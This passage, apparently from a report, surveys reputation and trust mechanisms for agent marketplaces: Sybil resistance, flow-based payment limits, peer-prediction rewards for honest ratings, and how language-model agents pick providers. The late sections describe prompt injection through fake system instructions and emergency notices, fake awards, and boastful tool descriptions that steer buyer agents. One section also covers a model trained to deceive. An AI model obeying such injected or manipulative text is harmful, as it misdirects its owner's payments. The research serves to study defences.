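The certificate issuer knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but not which one, provided the applicant waits a while before using it. Traders can treat anyone without a certificate as untrustworthy, so honest people will get one. In the model, this restores full cooperation without dues or fees.

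If one certificate covers every online market, a bad record follows its holder everywhere, but so does information that the holder may want to keep separate. People could also borrow or buy other people's certificates. For software agents, the certificate would have to belong to the agent's owner, because the owner can copy the program as often as they like.

### Why tests cannot exclude fake identities

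Certificates need an issuer that everyone trusts, which many open systems were designed to avoid. Without such an issuer, a client could try to test whether two names belong to different parties by giving both a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute or storing a large random file.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that such tests give little protection against fake identities. A test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass it under 1,000 names. The client also has to test all names at the same time, or the attacker can use the same computer to pass under any number of names, one after another. If the test measures storage, the client can catch such an attacker later by repeatedly asking for random pieces of the file, but honest participants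 then have to fill most of their disks with test data.

Letting accepted names vouch for new ones gives attackers further openings. If a new name needs ten vouchers, an attacker with ten accepted names can vouch for as many others as it likes. Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest participant can get extra names accepted if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can present a different name to each group of ten, and all 100 names will then have enough vouchers.

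A network without a central authority can exclude fake identities only if all participants have nearly the same resources and all test one another at the same time, and if the number of participants who must vouch for an identity is larger than the number of bad participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. He also warned that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central organisation allocates, so a proposed privacy feature that changed how addresses work would have weakened the network's protection against fake identities.

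### Why a symmetric score can be copied

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric scoring rule can make fake identities useless, unless it never ranks any agent above another. Such a rule doesn't help a client choose. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, so that an agent's score stays the same when all the agents change their names.

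The proof works by copying the network. Suppose the rule ranks an attacker below some honest agent. The attacker creates a fake counterpart of every agent and makes the fakes rate one another exactly as the originals do. The rule can't distinguish the two identical halves of the resulting network, so it gives each fake the same score as its original. The attacker then controls an identity that ranks as high as the best honest agent.

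In the three-peer example used earlier for EigenTrust, the scores were 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. If C creates a copy of the network with fake peers and no peer is trusted in advance, the real and fake halves each end up with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake A ties with the real one for first place, and C controls 60% of all trust instead of 20%.

An attacker may not need to copy so much. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which just one extra identity is enough to beat any useful symmetric rule in some network.

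The proof doesn't apply if the scores start from a particular agent. When A calculates scores, the calculation starts from the real A, so trust flows to B and C but never reaches the copies, which score zero. Such a starting point is necessary to resist fake identities, but not sufficient. EigenTrust starts from peers trusted in advance, yet a closed group can still multiply any trust that an honest peer gives it by mistake.

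### Treating trust as limited capacity

To prevent this multiplication, a client can treat trust as a limited capacity. The capacity of each link in the network is the amount of money one agent is prepared to risk on another. The client's trust in a stranger is the *maximum flow* between them, meaning the most money that can travel over all routes together without exceeding the capacity of any link.

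*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which honest agents have two links to an attacker, each with a capacity of 10. The attacker may create thousands of identities and connect them by links with a capacity of 1,000. But every route from an honest agent to these identities crosses one of the two original links, so together they can take no more than 20. If the clients instead allowed 20 for each identity with good ratings, 10,000 identities could take 200,000.

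This approach doesn't require identifying the fake identities, but other defences try to find them. SybilGuard and SybilRank, for example, assume that few links connect honest agents to fake ones, and follow short random paths from agents known to be honest. But *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of the network can defeat this kind of method.

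Maximum flow works better for limiting losses than for ranking providers. According to Loiseau, an attacker can't use extra identities to raise its own score, but it can still improve its rank. Suppose a client trusts provider S up to 10 and provider W up to 5, and S trusts W up to 10. W's score is 15, because it gets 5 directly and 10 through S. If S withdraws its trust in W, W falls to 5 and S ranks first with 10. PathRank, a method based on the shortest path from the client, avoids this problem. This is because an agent can affect only the paths that run through it, and these lead to agents already ranked below it.

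*Anduin* (2026) applies maximum flow to markets of AI agents. Each route runs from a buyer to a provider it has already paid, then to another buyer who paid the same provider, and finally to the candidate. No candidate can score more than the buyer has paid its known providers in total. If the exporter's program has paid 30 to one translator and 20 to another, the highest possible score is 50. Several candidates may reach 50, and the buyer then can't use the score to choose between them.

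### How AgentValve limits payments

AgentValve, published in October 2026, uses the same idea to decide whether an agent may make a payment at all. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces, but replaces the marketplace's operator with a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Suppose the exporter's program wants to pay a translator 5 and knows it only through an intermediary:

1. Software outside the blockchain looks for a route with at least 5 of free capacity on each link. Larger payments can be split among several routes.
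2. The blockchain program checks the route, transfers the money and reserves 5 on both links, so that nobody else can use the same capacity in the meantime.
3. The exporter's program reports on the result. A positive report frees the reserved capacity and adds 5 to the exporter's direct link to the translator. A neutral report only frees the capacity. A negative report destroys it permanently.

If no report arrives before a deadline, the system assumes a neutral one. The translator receives its money immediately, so unlike escrow, AgentValve doesn't help the exporter recover the payment. It protects the honest agents as a group by limiting how much they could lose from that point on.

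In the example with two links, if an attacker cheats clients out of 5 and the victims report it, the remaining capacity falls from 20 to 15. To get more capacity, the attacker has to satisfy honest clients first. A seller that makes 50 honest sales at $1 each gains at most $50 of new capacity, which would not be enough on its own for the $100 fraud described earlier.

A hostile buyer could also attack by sending payments along routes through honest agents and then complaining falsely to destroy the capacity of those routes. To use such a route, the buyer first needs a link to an honest agent, which it can create only by paying an honest provider and reporting satisfaction. Each false complaint also uses up part of that link. If routes may have at most H links, the total damage to links between honest agents cannot exceed H − 1 times what the attackers have paid honest agents. With H = 6,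 attackers that have paid 100 can destroy at most 500.

This limit is less of a deterrent than it seems. The attacker may have received useful services or a refund for the 100 it paid, and neither reduces the capacity it gained. It can also repeatedly make a payment and leave the capacity reserved until the deadline, which blocks other buyers without any complaint.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 agents derived from Ethereum transactions, with as many as 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the links into the attacker's group, while two simple methods that added up everyone's positive reports allowed 10,000 times as much. The test confirms that the program follows the mathematics, but they kept the capacity of those links fixed, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could earn by winning honest agents'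 trust over time.

In the tests of hostile buyers, a worst-case route with 16 links produced exactly the predicted damage of 15 times the payment. On the Ethereum network, average damage never exceeded 3.6 times the payment, because narrow links further along the route limited it.

A payment over a single direct link would cost between $0.04 and $0.21 in blockchain fees, about three times as much as an ordinary transfer. Most payments should be of this kind, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between parties that had dealt with each other before. A payment over a single route of eight links would cost between $0.11 and $0.56. These fees hardly matter for a forty-page contract but are too high for payments of a cent.

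The main weakness is that the guarantee covers the amount at risk at one moment, not total losses over time. If a client can't recognise bad work before the deadline, the capacity becomes free again and the provider can cheat the next client. The exporter's program could easily be such a client. A longer deadline would give the customer in Kraków time to complain, but it would also tie up capacity that others need.

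### Honest strangers without a path

A limit based on links excludes honest providers whom nobody connected to the client has ever used, so the exclusion is worst in young markets, where most providers are newcomers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 possible payments of up to about $12 on the Ethereum network. In 44 cases, no combination of routes had enough capacity to carry the payment. Even with up to eight routes of ten links each, AgentValve allowed only half of the payments. But on an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, it allowed at least 99% with two or more routes of up to ten links.

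Longer routes help strangers but also let hostile buyers do more damage. With routes limited to two links, AgentValve allowed 13% of the payments on the Ethereum network, and false complaints could destroy no more than the attackers had paid. With a limit of ten links, false complaints could destroy up to nine times what the attackers had paid.

To let newcomers in, AgentValve relies on TrustRoots, a few agents that everyone assumes to be honest. A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of capacity from a TrustRoot. If it pays 10, it can take orders worth 10 at a time from clients that would otherwise have no path to it. As long as clients report cheating, a provider that cheats them would only recover its fee. The fee is another form of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, and honest newcomers have to pay it too. The TrustRoots also bring back a small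 central authority, although they don't have to approve each provider.

### Deposits and verified identity

A deposit costs an honest provider less than a fee because the provider gets it back on leaving. Suppose a translator could save 3 on each careless job and complete ten jobs before the first bad rating appears. A fee would have to exceed 30 to deter it from cheating on all ten and starting again under a new identity. A deposit of the same size would cost an honest translator only the interest, or 1.5 a year at 5%. Friedman and Resnick still preferred fees, because a fee does not require an authority to judge the provider's conduct.

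A client may also accept a stranger it would otherwise turn away if it receives the stranger's deposit when the work is bad. The exporter's contract, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, normally requires a trust score of 0.8. If the exporter received 30 from a deposit after a failure, the loss would fall to 10 and a complete stranger's score of 0.5 would be just enough. But if the exporter could prove only three in ten failures, the deposit would have to be 100.

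Deposits are less effective against fake raters. An attacker has to lock up money for all its fake raters at the same time, which limits their number, but it gets all the money back unless somebody exposes them.

Verified identity deals with whitewashing and fake raters, and it doesn't require strangers to have connections or capital. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. In practice, somebody has to check each applicant by hand or in person, and the issuer must detect and cancel stolen identities. One proposed check is the "pseudonym party", where people collect their certificates at a physical gathering. If all the gatherings take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This tests everyone simultaneously, which Douceur thought impractical for computers. "Soulbound" tokens, which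 record a person's credentials and cannot be transferred, are meant to stop people from selling identities.

Verifying a company's identity offers limited protection, because its owner can register a new company after ruining the old one's reputation. A certificate would have to identify the people behind the company to prevent this. Even then, an owner could pay real people with genuine certificates to post false ratings, and neither an identity check nor a limit on the number of names would detect it.

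## How can raters be given a reason to tell the truth?

A client with a genuine certificate can still sell its rating. Filters remove some unfair ratings afterwards, but a market can also try to pay raters so that honesty earns them more than lying.

Without such payments, the exporter's program has little reason to rate its translator. Finding out how good the Polish was takes effort, and the rating mostly helps other clients, including the exporter's competitors. The translator might also offer a discount in return for praise. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, add that people may hold back criticism to be nice or because they fear retaliation.

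A flat fee per report doesn't help much, because raters earn as much for a false report as for a true one. The news site Slashdot gave users points for rating comments, and its staff noticed that some users rated comments faster than anyone could have read them.

If nobody can check the reports, the market can only compare them with each other. The simplest way is to pay two raters whenever they agree, but this can penalize honest raters. Suppose nine in ten translators are good, good ones satisfy 80% of their clients and bad ones satisfy 30%. A client that has a bad experience should still expect a 66% chance that another client of the same translator will be satisfied, so it is more likely to be paid if it reports "good".

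### Paying for a good prediction

Miller and colleagues' method, called peer prediction, pays a rater for how well its report predicts another rater's report. Suppose now that only half of the translators are good. Before the exporter's program has any experience of a translator, the chance that another client is satisfied is 0.55. A good experience raises this to 0.66 and a bad one lowers it to 0.41. The market pays the program as follows:

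1. The program reports "good" or "bad".
2. The market calculates q, the chance that another client of the same translator will report "good". This is 0.66 if the program reported "good" and 0.41 if it reported "bad".
3. The market looks up the report of one such client and sets x to 1 if it is "good" and 0 if it is "bad".
4. It pays the program 1 − (x − q)².

| | The other client reports "good" | The other client reports "bad" |
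|---|---|---|
| The program reports "good" | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| The program reports "bad" | 0.65 | 0.83 |

After a bad experience, an honest report earns 0.76 on average and a lie earns 0.69. To see why honesty wins, let p be the true chance that the other client reports "good". The average payment is then

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

The program's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. A lie makes the market use the wrong q and reduces the program's payment by (0.66 − 0.41)², or about 0.064. A payment formula that rewards a true prediction more than any other is called a proper scoring rule. Miller and colleagues also discuss a logarithmic rule. Its payments vary less in one standard case, but it can impose unlimited penalties when an unlikely event happens. Under either rule, the rater can leave the arithmetic to the market, as long as it trusts the market to do it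 properly.

An advantage of 0.064 would not stop a program from taking a $1 bribe, so the market has to multiply all payments by about 16. An honest report then costs the market about $12 on average. Subtracting the same amount from every payment, so that the lowest is zero, reduces this to a little over $3 without changing the incentive. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings instead use a computer to find the lowest payments that keep honesty ahead by a chosen margin. For this market, their formula gives $3.66 for two "good" reports, $4.26 for two "bad" ones and nothing if the reports differ. Rewarding agreement works here because the rarer match pays more. The average cost is about $2.50 per honest report.

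The market has to pay a rater more to check a translation than to resist a bribe equal to the cost of checking. When the others are honest, a rater that always reports "good" without checking earns 0.74, only 0.03 less than one that checks and reports honestly. If checking costs $1, the market has to multiply the payments by about 35 to cover it.

Honest reports also cost more to obtain in a market where most providers are good. If nine in ten translators are good, one report changes the expected result of the next by only 0.12, so the advantage of honesty falls to 0.014. The payments must then be about 69 times as large to outweigh a $1 bribe.

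### What can break the link between raters

The method works only if one client's experience helps predict the next client's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* warns that this might not hold for a seller who strategically varies its quality. If a translator's work for one client reveals nothing about its work for another, q should be 0.55 after any experience, and a rater has no reason to look at the translation it received. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on economic research assisted by language models, describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades, which an internal reviewer rejected. It attributes the failure partly to this requirement, since a constant report does at least as well as an honest one if the score is unrelated to what the rater saw.

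The raters and the market must also agree on how common good providers are and how often each kind satisfies its clients. A program may lie to correct the market's prediction if it has information the market lacks, such as that the other client is a law firm that always gets the translator's best model. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report such beliefs separately, preferably before they use the service.

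### When everyone reports "good"

Honesty is the best choice only if the other raters are honest. If all clients always report "good", each earns 0.89, whereas honest clients earn 0.77 on average. A client that honestly reports a bad experience while everyone else reports "good" earns only 0.65, so nobody has a reason to start telling the truth. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and it is uninformative because the reports don't depend on how good the translators are. Always reporting "bad" is another uninformative equilibrium, in which each client earns 0.83.

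A bribe can therefore do more harm than the earlier calculation suggests. If a translator bribes so many raters that the rest expect praise, the payments meant to encourage honesty will reward the rest for praising the translator too.

Jurca and Faltings had already proved that this flaw affects every scheme that compares a good-or-bad report with just one other. Their example is a plumber who satisfies 75% of clients on average. A "good" report earns $1.54 if another client also reports "good", and a "bad" report earns $2.62 if another client also reports "bad". Clients earn about $1.40 on average if they all report honestly, but their most profitable agreement is to call every plumber bad, which earns them $2.62 each.

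They fix this by comparing each report with three others:

| "Good" reports among the other three | Payment for "good" | Payment for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a tiny amount | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $12.37 |
| 2 | $6.29 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | a tiny amount |

If all four clients report the same thing, they earn nothing, and any one of them would gain slightly by reporting something different. Honesty is now the only stable, non-random strategy that all four can share. The average cost of an honest report rises from $1.40 to about $1.82. But a satisfied client who reports honestly gets paid less than a quarter of the time, so clients might not see the payments as a reward for honesty.

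Clients can still cheat this scheme by agreeing on different roles. If three always report "good" and one always reports "bad", the three earn $6.29 each and the fourth gets a tiny amount. None gains by changing its report, and if they take turns in the bad role, they average about $4.70. Jurca and Faltings proved that no payments can rule out every agreement of this kind when all raters can coordinate in advance. If the raters can also compare reports after using the service, no payments can make honesty strictly better, because a rater that knows what the others will report can pick the better-paid answer, whatever its own experience.

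Collusion is easier to prevent if some raters are always honest. Payments can then make honesty the best choice for every member of a colluding group, whatever the other members do, as long as the group includes no more than half of the raters. In 5,000 randomly generated cases, the cost of these payments began to rise exponentially once the group exceeded about a third of the raters.

Jurca and Faltings also considered one owner with many identities, who cares only about their total earnings. Payments can usually make it most profitable for this owner to submit the right number of "good" and "bad" reports overall, often even if only one other rater is honest. This assumes each identity has used the service. The payments would do little to stop a translator from creating fake raters to praise itself, unless the praise is worth less to the translator than the payments it gives up.

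### Rewarding agreement only beyond chance

Another remedy relies on raters often rating several providers. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed the basic rule in 2013, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains and extends it. Suppose two clients have both used translator A, but only the first has used B and only the second has used C. Each client earns 1 if their reports on A agree, and loses 1 if the report on B agrees with the report on C.

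Two clients that always report "good" agree both on A and across B and C, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. In the market where half the translators are good, two honest clients agree on A 63% of the time and across B and C 50.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Each earns 0.125 on average. A client that never looks at its translations earns zero on average, whatever it reports.

The basic rule can fail when there are more than two possible grades. If two clients grade translations from 1 to 5, a 1 from one client makes both a 1 and a 2 from the other more likely, so both can earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. Shnayder and colleagues checked for this problem in 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other's work on 104 questions. The basic rule was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

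Correlated Agreement counts two grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If a 1 and a 2 meet this test, they already count as a match, so raters gain nothing by reporting both as the same grade. Raters can't earn more than they would by reporting honestly, and they earn less if they report without looking. The method loses some precision, because it can't always stop raters from reporting one grade as another when it treats the two alike.

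The methods differ in what they demand of the market:

| Method | What the market must know in advance | Providers to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | How common each kind of provider is and how often it satisfies clients | One |
| Collusion-resistant payments | The same | One, with several raters |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That two clients of the same provider tend to agree | At least three, with one in common |
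| Correlated Agreement | Which grades tend to occur together | At least three, or many if the market has to learn this from the reports |

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) notes that the best methods without such prior knowledge still needed an infinite number of tasks for their full guarantee. According to *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), Kong's DMI mechanism then achieved that guarantee with two raters, a finite number of tasks and no prior knowledge.

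The multi-task rules of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues also assume that the tasks are alike and independent, and that raters don't know which tasks they share. A platform that hands out pictures to label can arrange this by assigning them at random. But in a translation market, clients choose their own providers, often the ones with the best reputations, and the exporter's program may use only one or two of them.

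### Do people and programs respond as predicted?

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported a controlled experiment on peer prediction with nearly 2,000 people online. Each player secretly received an M&M or a gummy bear from one of two houses. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other. The players then told a clown which sweet they had, and he set their pay by comparing their claims. They played 20 or 30 rounds without talking to each other, but could see a summary of earlier claims.

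Under one rule with a single comparison, honesty earned players $0.91 per round, but each earned $1.50 if they all claimed M&M's. The share of games in which everyone did this rose from 8% to about 46%, and no more than about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Two rules for four players, designed to make unanimous answers unstable or poorly paid, stopped players from settling on them, but no game settled on honesty either. Many players seemed to answer more or less at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded.

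When the clown paid a flat $0.90 whatever the players claimed, two thirds told the truth in every round. This doesn't show that a market should pay flat fees, because the players could see their sweet without any effort and nobody bribed them, so they gave up nothing by being honest. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm in such cases and may be better suited to cases where raters give up much more by being honest than by answering strategically. Jurca and Faltings also expect software agents to be less generous than people and to lie whenever they gain by it.

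Other experiments have been more encouraging. Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) introduced a method that asks people for their own answers and for predictions of how others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists were more willing to admit to questionable research practices when this method was used.

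Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a test in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Those paid for matching a group of expert forecasters were about as accurate as those paid for matching the actual outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. But those paid for matching the experts may have assumed that the experts would be close to the truth, and they could not assume this of an ordinary fellow rater. After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann finds sparse and generally weak evidence that they improve honesty, and does not yet recommend using them. A major reason is that most are too complicated to explain to participants.

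The complexity of a payment rule should matter less for programs that learn from the payments they receive, because they don't need to understand the rule. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations of learning agents in which honesty was much more stable when it paid better than every other strategy. But such agents would also learn to lie if the rule paid more for lying.

### Language models as raters

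Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The model that gave the helpful answer scores

log(probability afterwards) − log(probability before)

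A rater scores log 3, or about 1.1, if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, and zero if its answer leaves the estimate unchanged.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Language models asked to judge the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. This suggests that a small program could help to keep much stronger raters honest. However, the owner of a rater in an open market may not retrain it to prefer ratings that score well.

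The guarantee of honesty again assumes that all the models share the same expectations. Qiu and colleagues prove that it still holds approximately when expectations differ, provided there are enough participants and experts and their expectations are drawn independently from the same population. If most clients in a market use the same few language models, their expectations may not be diverse enough to meet these conditions.

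Shared errors are a more serious problem, because peer prediction can't distinguish them from knowledge. Suppose half the translators write fluent Polish, fluency is unrelated to accuracy, and all but one of the clients' programs use the same language model, which approves any fluent text. Under the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule, two such programs always agree about a translator they share and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.5 each. The remaining client pays a lawyer to check accuracy, agrees with the programs half the time in both cases, and earns nothing. The programs may all be reporting honestly and without colluding, but the payments still discourage the only client that knows which contracts are wrong.

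People can also coordinate on the wrong thing, such as a translator's price. Shnayder and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion to check a random share of reports against the truth. Using different models as raters might also help, but only if they make different mistakes.

### Measuring instead of asking

If the market can check a report, it doesn't need peer prediction. Lehmann explains that honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other raters do, so raters gain nothing by agreeing to all say "good". Each report needs only some chance of being checked, provided the reward or penalty is large enough.

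Suppose an expert in legal Polish charges $100 to check a contract, and the market sends the expert one contract in 20. The checks cost an average of $5 per report, about twice as much as the lowest peer-prediction payments that would deter a $1 bribe. If a rater loses a deposit of more than $20 when the expert finds a false report, a $1 bribe is no longer worth taking. The expert can also catch errors that all the language models share. But honest raters sometimes misjudge a translation, so the market should take the deposit only for clear or repeated errors.

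The market may not need raters' opinions on qualities that software can measure. Clients' software timed web services for Liu and colleagues' registry, and the exporter's program could similarly record whether the file arrived on time, whether any pages are missing and whether the sums of money in the Polish text match the original. The market would still need to place some test orders of its own to catch false measurements. Peer prediction is more useful for qualities that neither software nor an expert can determine, such as whether Polish customers like an advertising slogan.

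## How well do language-model agents choose whom to rely on?

Under the beta model or TRAVOS, a provider can improve its score only through good work or false ratings. If the client runs on a language model, a provider can also try to persuade it. The client reads the six translators' descriptions, offers and reviews, and this text reaches the model alongside the owner's instructions. Boasting confidently or happening to make the first offer can therefore help a translator more than a long record. The translators may run on language models too, and such sellers have invented product features when competition was strong.

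### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market in which language models act as both buyers and sellers. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, writes to restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. Each restaurant's agent knows the restaurant's menu, prices and amenities. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 restaurants, and the researchers repeated the tests with contractors in place of restaurants. The market kept no ratings, so customers' agents had to judge businesses by what they read.

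The researchers measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items requested. The fit is 1 if the business provides everything on the customer's list and 0 otherwise. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who also wants live music gains $10 by paying $12 at a suitable restaurant, but loses $9 by paying $9 at one without live music.

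When the market gave each agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. When agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did better than a customer who buys the cheapest matching dish without asking about amenities, but no better than one who chooses at random among restaurants that have everything requested.

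Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting many unsuitable businesses fills the model's context with irrelevant messages and makes an early bad offer more likely. The exporter's software should therefore probably use trust scores to shorten the list of translators before the model sees it.

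### The first offer usually wins

Early offers had an advantage because the agents usually accepted the first one they received, in 60% to 100% of cases depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some tests. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers when it hired contractors, but it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although in this case it was only 4.5 times.

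The test probably used identical businesses, as a companion test of list order did. If so, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the result shows only that agents don't wait to compare. When providers differ, taking the first offer lowers the average gain. Suppose three translators with trust scores of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.83 reply in random order. All three pass the exporter's threshold of 0.8 for a contract with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40. Accepting the first offer brings 4.5 on average, while waiting for all three and choosing the one with the highest score brings 7.5. Providers would also learn to spend money on faster replies instead of better translations.

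The exporter's software could hold the offers until a deadline and then show them to the model together, in random order. This would give every translator an equal chance, but the model might still not pick the best one. Models can also favour a position in a list. In the companion test, the leading models chose almost evenly among three identical restaurants, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the last one 57% of the time, and 67% of the time when choosing among contractors.

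### Fake awards and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some descriptions claimed awards the business had never won or 50,000 satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The rest used prompt injection, text written to look like instructions to the model. The basic version used fake system instructions to choose the restaurant first. The stronger version used a fake emergency notice saying that the authorities had closed or were investigating its competitors.

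Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also paid the manipulative businesses little in most tests, although the emergency message had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator, and ordinary sales tricks worked on them too. Fake awards and invented popularity were especially effective on the two open models.

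All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave quite differently. A model that is good at spotting manipulation may still compare offers badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate, but in some tests it was one of the two models that always took the first offer.

### How one sentence can change the choice

A provider can attract a language model with ordinary advertising, without fake awards or hidden instructions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured the effect of adding such advertising to the description of a tool, a program that the model can call. The model sees only the tool's name, description and required inputs.

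The researchers took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with the one tool needed to answer it. They added a copy of that tool and changed only its description. They tested every pair in both orders because models can favour whichever tool comes first. When the two tools were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original.

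| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective and asks the model to use it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says the tool is "actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Adds an example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Says that OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Says that over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All of these, in a longer description | 12.2 | 11.2 |

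The tools were identical, so the choice did not harm the user here, and GPT-4.1 still handled about 80% of requests correctly. In a real market, the same sentence could lead an agent to send the exporter's contract to a worse translator. A sentence that works on one model may also work on every client that uses that model, whereas a human advertiser persuades only some customers.

Each of these edits gave the tool an advantage on average across ten models. o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was the most sensitive to the boast in the first row. It used tools with this boast 17 times as often as their competitors, so extra reasoning does not seem to be a reliable defence. Any provider can easily add a boast. When a tool with the first boast competed against one with all the edits, the ten models used the two tools almost equally often. If everyone boasts, the boasts no longer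 help a client choose, but a provider with a plain and honest description still loses business.

It is unclear why these phrases work. *BiasBusters* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for bias in tool selection, suggests that training models on human preferences might reward certain styles of description. Its preliminary checks also suggest that models often give no explicit reason for choosing a tool, so an owner may learn little from the model's explanation.

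Faghih and colleagues expect only limited benefit from making models less sensitive to wording, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They propose giving clients information about how each tool has performed for other agents. A trusted third party or a decentralised network could collect this information, and a public registry such as ERC-8004 could store it. This is a reputation system, so it would need defences against unfair ratings and Sybil identities.

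### Do language models use a record well?

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a reputation system for language-model agents. After each meeting, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner and adds a score from −1 to 1. It can pass the opinion on as gossip, and decides whether to deal with that partner again. The language model makes all these judgements without a formula.

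The researchers tested RepuNet in three games, running each five times with 20 GPT-4o mini agents. In the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, that agent earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In the second, agents decide whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that benefits everyone. In the third, an investor gives money to a partner, the money doubles, and the partner can break a promise about how to share it. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

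| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents in the last row had the same model, a memory and a changing network of contacts, but formed no opinions of each other. Gossip added only two to four points to what reputation achieved alone. One reason may be that agents mostly praised each other, so gossip would seldom have warned anyone about a cheat. In the energy game, about 90% of it was positive.

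It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing better partners, because RepuNet also makes each agent record an estimate of its own reputation, which may improve its behaviour directly. A test with meaningless scores would have helped to separate the two effects, but Ren and colleagues did not run one.

A second system, RAPS, described in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, uses reputation to decide which agents should work on a task. It matches each message to agents whose declared roles fit and steers work away from those with bad scores. The researchers tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge questions, and told some of the agents to give misleading reasoning. All the agents used the same model.

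| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Accuracy with reputation | Accuracy without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

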